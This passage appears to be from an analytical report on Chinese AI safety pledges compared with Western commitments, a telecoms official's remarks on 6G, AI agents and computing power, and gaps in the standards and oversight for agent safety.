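In early February 2026, 13 companies joined a set of AIIA commitments on agent safety, which the Framework no longer covered. In July, Tencent, Baidu, Meituan and 28 other companies signed a separate pact on how agents handle personal information, as 新浪网's *《智能体个人信息保护自律公约》发布 31家企业共促AI生态规范* (2026) reported.

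### Convergence with Western practice

Singer saw the 2024 pledges as a sign that Chinese and Western developers were beginning to agree on basic safeguards. He hoped that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul commitments at the Paris summit in February 2025. Zhipu had been the only Chinese company to sign in Seoul, and by spring 2025 Concordia AI counted three Chinese signatories. Alibaba and DeepSeek had still not signed in November 2025, according to *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), a table by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that grades AI companies on safety.

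In the same table, the institute rated Z.ai more favourably. It found that the company had published a safety framework and was implementing it, the same rating it gave OpenAI. AI Frontiers had written earlier that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments. The two judgements are compatible if "fulfilled" means full implementation, though by that standard several Western companies had not fulfilled the commitments either. The institute could not tell how far Google DeepMind and Meta had implemented their frameworks.

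Some Chinese developers have also changed what they do. Headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* from September and October 2026 mention a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 model, a new safety department at ByteDance and curbs on the use of Kimi for cyberattacks. In a staged release, a developer ordinarily gives a small group access first and watches for problems. These steps are better evidence of convergence than another signed commitment, because each requires the company to give something up.

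It is less clear that the pledges caused any of this. Moonshot, which makes Kimi, was not among the 22 signatories. Commercial worries, pressure from regulators or the growing power of the models could have led companies to take the same steps. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, found that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance, while regulators concentrate on controlling content. If that is right, a voluntary pledge on frontier risks will influence a company less than the rules it must follow to stay in business.

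The lack of penalties is a fair criticism, but it applies to American companies too. On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and other companies signed an accord on frontier AI at the White House. The accord is also voluntary and has no penalties, as China National Radio's *多家美科技企业签署人工智能安全自律协议* (2026) pointed out. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Western companies' own safety frameworks have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds or truly independent audits.

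The American accord contains two promises that the Chinese pledges lack. Each company promises to bring in an independent outside reviewer, and to have an independent committee of its board make sure that managers fix any problems found. Adding an outside reviewer to the Chinese pledges would probably improve them more than adding signatories, if the reviewer could publish its findings about each company by name.

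The Chinese pledges could still matter a good deal if the government turns them into rules, which Singer notes has happened before. In 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups under CAICT officials drew up recommendations and an industry self-discipline pledge, which became a foundation for China's binding regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

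## Wang on AI, computing power and networks

Wang read out the Global Declaration on 6G Development Principles (全球6G发展理念宣言) at the 6G conference in Shanghai on 24 November 2026. The 6G promotion group that she heads released it with international organisations, industry alliances and companies. Yicai reported that more than 30 organisations and companies supported it. The report's headline credited Wang with the view that 6G and AI will strengthen each other (双向赋能).

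That phrase comes from the declaration, which Jin (金, 2026) reproduces in full in *“全球6G发展理念宣言”发布*. It is the agreed position of the group and its partners, and Wang presumably shares it. The same is true of the call for "profitable" business models, which Yicai also attributed to her.

The declaration has five principles: built-in AI, energy efficiency, security, open cooperation and innovation that serves the economy. Under the first, 6G networks would supply data, AI models, computing power and sensing as well as connections. Sensing means using radio signals to detect objects, much as radar does.

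### How 6G and AI could help each other

AI could reduce the amount of data a network carries. In *张平院士：6G构筑未来世界的神经网络*, Zhang Ping (张平, 2026) gives the example of someone asking a smart speaker to play a song. The speaker needs only the words "play" and "song", so an AI model could pick them out and send them instead of the recording. Mobile voice coding commonly uses about 12,000 bits per second, so a two-second request takes about 24,000 bits. The two words take fewer than 100 bits as text.

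Zhang, an engineer at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, is promoting his own team's work. In 2024 the team sent speech this way by shortwave radio from Beijing to Xi'an, which he says is about 1,200 km away. An obvious weakness of the method is that the sender's model determines which information matters. If the model misinterprets the request, the receiver gets a clear message with the wrong content.

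A network can help AI by running a model close to the machine that uses it. A small warehouse robot, for example, could send camera images to a computer at a nearby base station and get instructions back. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so a round trip to a data centre 1,500 km away adds at least 15 milliseconds to the time the model takes to run.

Whether that delay matters depends on the task. CAICT's yearly study of the AI industry describes a system from the American company Figure AI that reasons 7 to 9 times a second but controls the robot's body 200 times a second, or once every 5 milliseconds. A distant data centre could handle the reasoning, but the movement control needs a processor on the robot or very close to it.

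### Wang's own remarks

The press reported Wang's own views on AI at two events earlier in 2026, though she has probably discussed the subject elsewhere. The first was a forum in Beijing in early July on the "agent internet", a network on which AI agents find and deal with one another. According to Yicai, she said AI was moving from breakthroughs in single abilities to systematic use and becoming closely tied to networks, computing power, data and industry platforms.

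She also said that agents increasingly need to connect and coordinate across platforms and companies, but that the agent internet was still at an early, exploratory stage, with its technology, standards and business models unsettled. This coordination problem is the closest she came to naming a bottleneck, and a better model or more chips would not solve it.

If 50 companies each offered an agent and every pair needed a custom connection, programmers would have to build 1,225 connections (50 × 49 ÷ 2). With a common standard, each company would adapt its agent once, for a total of 50 adaptations.

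Wang's reported remarks imply that industry should develop such standards, but they contain no detailed recommendations. The detailed recommendations came from another speaker, Han Xia of an MIIT advisory committee, who called for more research, pilot infrastructure, new applications and governance alongside development.

China had just published its first national standards for connecting agents, GB/Z 185—2026. The seven parts cover areas such as identity codes, how an agent describes its abilities and how it calls software tools. Xinhua reported that more than 70 companies, universities and institutes helped write the series. The "Z" marks it as guidance, so nobody has to comply, and developers can also choose foreign protocols such as Anthropic's MCP and Google's A2A. Wang's description of the standards as unsettled was therefore fair even after the series came out.

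She spoke again on 4 November, at a press briefing before the 6G conference. Zhang Jing (张静, 2026), in *6G研发进入关键窗口期*, reports that she expected the first international 6G standard in the first half of 2029 and the conditions for commercial service around 2030. She saw connection between agents as an important addition in 6G and thought agents could become major new users of the network.

Wang gave examples of what might follow, but presented them only as possibilities. People may touch their phone screens less as agents take over tasks, though companies have not settled what an "agent phone" should look like. Robots may use 6G as they become more common, and phones and cars may connect through satellites where there is no ground coverage. Her caution is sensible, since many of the industrial uses that promoters of 5G forecast have been slow to arrive.

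### AI+ and the June 2026 plan

These remarks fit the national AI+ (人工智能+) programme, which the State Council set out in August 2025 to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public services and government. Its targets are for adoption of agents and new smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 also calls for full implementation of AI+.

In June 2026 MIIT applied the programme to its own industry in a plan for AI and communications, with 17 tasks for the years to 2028. Guo (郭, 2026), in *“人工智能+信息通信”创新发展部署17项任务*, lists the main targets for 2028:

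- Networks should begin to reach a high level of autonomy, which means that they find and fix faults with little human help.
- The industry should have at least 30 "high-value" uses of AI, along with some typical applications and specialised agents.
- Within cities, computing power that users can reach in one millisecond should have at least 75% coverage.

The last target is the easiest to measure, although "coverage" could mean area, population or something else. If the millisecond is for a round trip, the computer can be at most 100 km away, and in practice it must be closer because network equipment adds delay.

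Explaining the policy to reporters, an MIIT official said telecoms operators already use AI to predict faults, save energy and answer customers, according to National Business Daily (每日经济新闻). They also supply AI developers with networks and computing power, and they combine the two in services such as automated visual inspection for factories. The first principle of the declaration Wang read out five months later describes much the same two-way relationship, so it presented to an international audience a policy that MIIT had already adopted at home.

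### Do the figures support the case?

Some of the enthusiasm for new networks rests on forecasts of traffic from agents. At an internet conference in July, the engineer Wu Hequan said that global internet traffic would rise from 1.1–1.3 zettabytes a month in 2025 to 5.5–7 in 2030, with agents producing 60% of the total. (A zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes.) Xinhua also quoted him as forecasting annual growth of 60 to 90%, but his totals imply only about 33 to 45%. At 60% a year, traffic in 2030 would be roughly twice his 2030 figure.

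Computing power is harder to judge because China's total counts installed equipment, whether or not anyone uses it. When MIIT published its plan, China had 1,882 EFLOPS of computing power for AI. One EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second. The figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, which is less precise than the 64-bit arithmetic used to rank supercomputers.

CAICT itself has doubts on that point. In a November 2025 study of AI computing centres, it found large differences in how heavily they were used, and said that those led by local governments or state-owned investment platforms in particular needed to deliver more value. It also said that training a large foundation model takes a cluster of around ten thousand advanced chips, whereas a much smaller centre can run finished models or train small ones.

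This explains how a country can have both idle computers and a shortage of computing power. A better network could send a hospital's requests to an underused centre in another city, but it could not easily turn ten small centres into one large training cluster, because the chips in such a cluster exchange data constantly. Wang's call for coordination is therefore more convincing for running models than for training them.

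Pan Helin, an economist on an MIIT expert committee, told National Business Daily that better networks would let companies in eastern China use computing power from the west in real time. That is plausible for a chatbot, whose user won't notice a 15-millisecond delay, but impossible for anything that needs an answer within one millisecond. Pan also listed unclear business models and the lack of a common protocol for scheduling different kinds of computers among the unsolved problems, which are similar to those Wang sees in the agent internet. Telecoms operators are expanding anyway, and by September they had announced ambitious plans for AI computing, according to China Daily's *AI-powered computing, connectivity in focus* (2026).

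CAICT's figures also partly test Wang's claim that AI is moving into systematic use. The institute estimated China's core AI industry at more than 900 billion yuan in 2024, up 24%, and expected it to pass 1.2 trillion in 2025. It counted more than 6,000 AI companies at the end of 2025. These numbers depend on what counts as AI, and China Daily's *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models* (2025) reported that in July 2025 the authorities were still working out how to measure the industry's size. The industry could also grow by selling mostly chatbots, so growth alone doesn't show that AI is in systematic use.

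Usage figures are better evidence. CAICT forecast that public cloud services in China would process 2,000 trillion tokens for outside customers in 2025. Tokens are the fragments of text that language models read and write. The research firm IDC put the 2024 figure at 114 trillion, so use seems to have grown enormously, although the two figures come from different organisations.

More than half of the calls to these services were for uses such as text processing, role play, assistants, search, coding and marketing. This count leaves out models that factories and hospitals may run on their own computers. Even so, the figures are much stronger evidence that people use AI heavily than that companies have built it into their operations. CAICT also called data quality a bottleneck for industry-specific models, which is a different obstacle from the one Wang stressed and one that a common standard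 for agents would not fix. When it assessed data at several large state-owned enterprises, it found missing details, repeated content and material unrelated to the business.

### Where safety comes in

In the two press accounts of Wang's comments, in July and on 4 November, she talks about technology, standards and commercial use but not AI safety. Reporters may have left out something she said. In July, it was Han who said that safety governance needed improvement.

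The declaration makes security a separate principle. The signatories want trust to rest on "technical evidence and facts", with protection for privacy, encryption that can withstand quantum computers, and security for the AI built into the network. The wording about evidence is probably aimed partly at governments that have kept Huawei and ZTE out of their 5G networks. Nearly all of this concerns the safety of the network, and a secure network could still carry the instructions of an AI agent that empties someone's bank account.

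MIIT's June plan has a similar emphasis. According to China.com's summary, its security tasks are mostly about using AI as a tool, for instance against spam texts, nuisance calls and telephone fraud, with much less about the dangers of AI itself.

The tension between fast deployment and safety was a prominent topic in China that year. Fudan University's *Advancing Inclusive AI Development through Global Governance* (2026) called the balance between innovation and security a key issue at the World AI Conference in July. On 4 November, the day of Wang's briefing, Wu told a forum in Wuzhen that agents keep learning and changing and can call on other agents, which makes it hard to regulate them and to decide who is liable. Science and Technology Daily (科技日报) reported his remarks.

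Suppose a company tests its shopping agent in March. By June the agent has changed, and it hands payments to another company's agent, though nobody has tested the two together. If a customer loses money, each company can blame the other. Common standards could make this problem worse by making agents easier to connect. With 50 agents, a standard cuts the work of connecting them from 1,225 jobs to 50, but there are still 1,225 pairs that might interact badly.

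Chinese officials usually reply that standards serve both aims. Gan Xiaobin of MIIT said in July that they should drive innovation in agents, speed up their use and fill in the rules on safety and ethics. An identity code, for example, lets a hotel recognise a customer's agent and also helps an investigator trace it. Safety matters for commercial growth too. Chen Liang of Ant Group told the Wuzhen forum that the use of agents will be limited by whether people can entrust tasks to them.

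The reply is right about identity but less convincing about timing. Liu Xiangang, a vice president of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, said in July that standards for auditing agents and for their transactions were still to come. So Chinese standards bodies have told developers how to connect agents before settling how to check what the agents did. Some safeguards also have drawbacks that standards can't remove. Pan pointed out that moving data between regions creates privacy risks, and that computing on encrypted data to avoid them uses more energy.

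The 2G standard, from Wang's own field of mobile communications, is a warning about security flaws in standards. It required a phone to prove its identity to the network, but not the reverse. Criminals in China exploited this by using fake base stations to send fraudulent texts. The 3G standard fixed the flaw, but for years afterwards attackers could push many phones back to 2G.

Engineers have until 2029 to build better protection into the first 6G standard. But agents already run on today's networks, and the AI+ target of 70% adoption is set for 2027.
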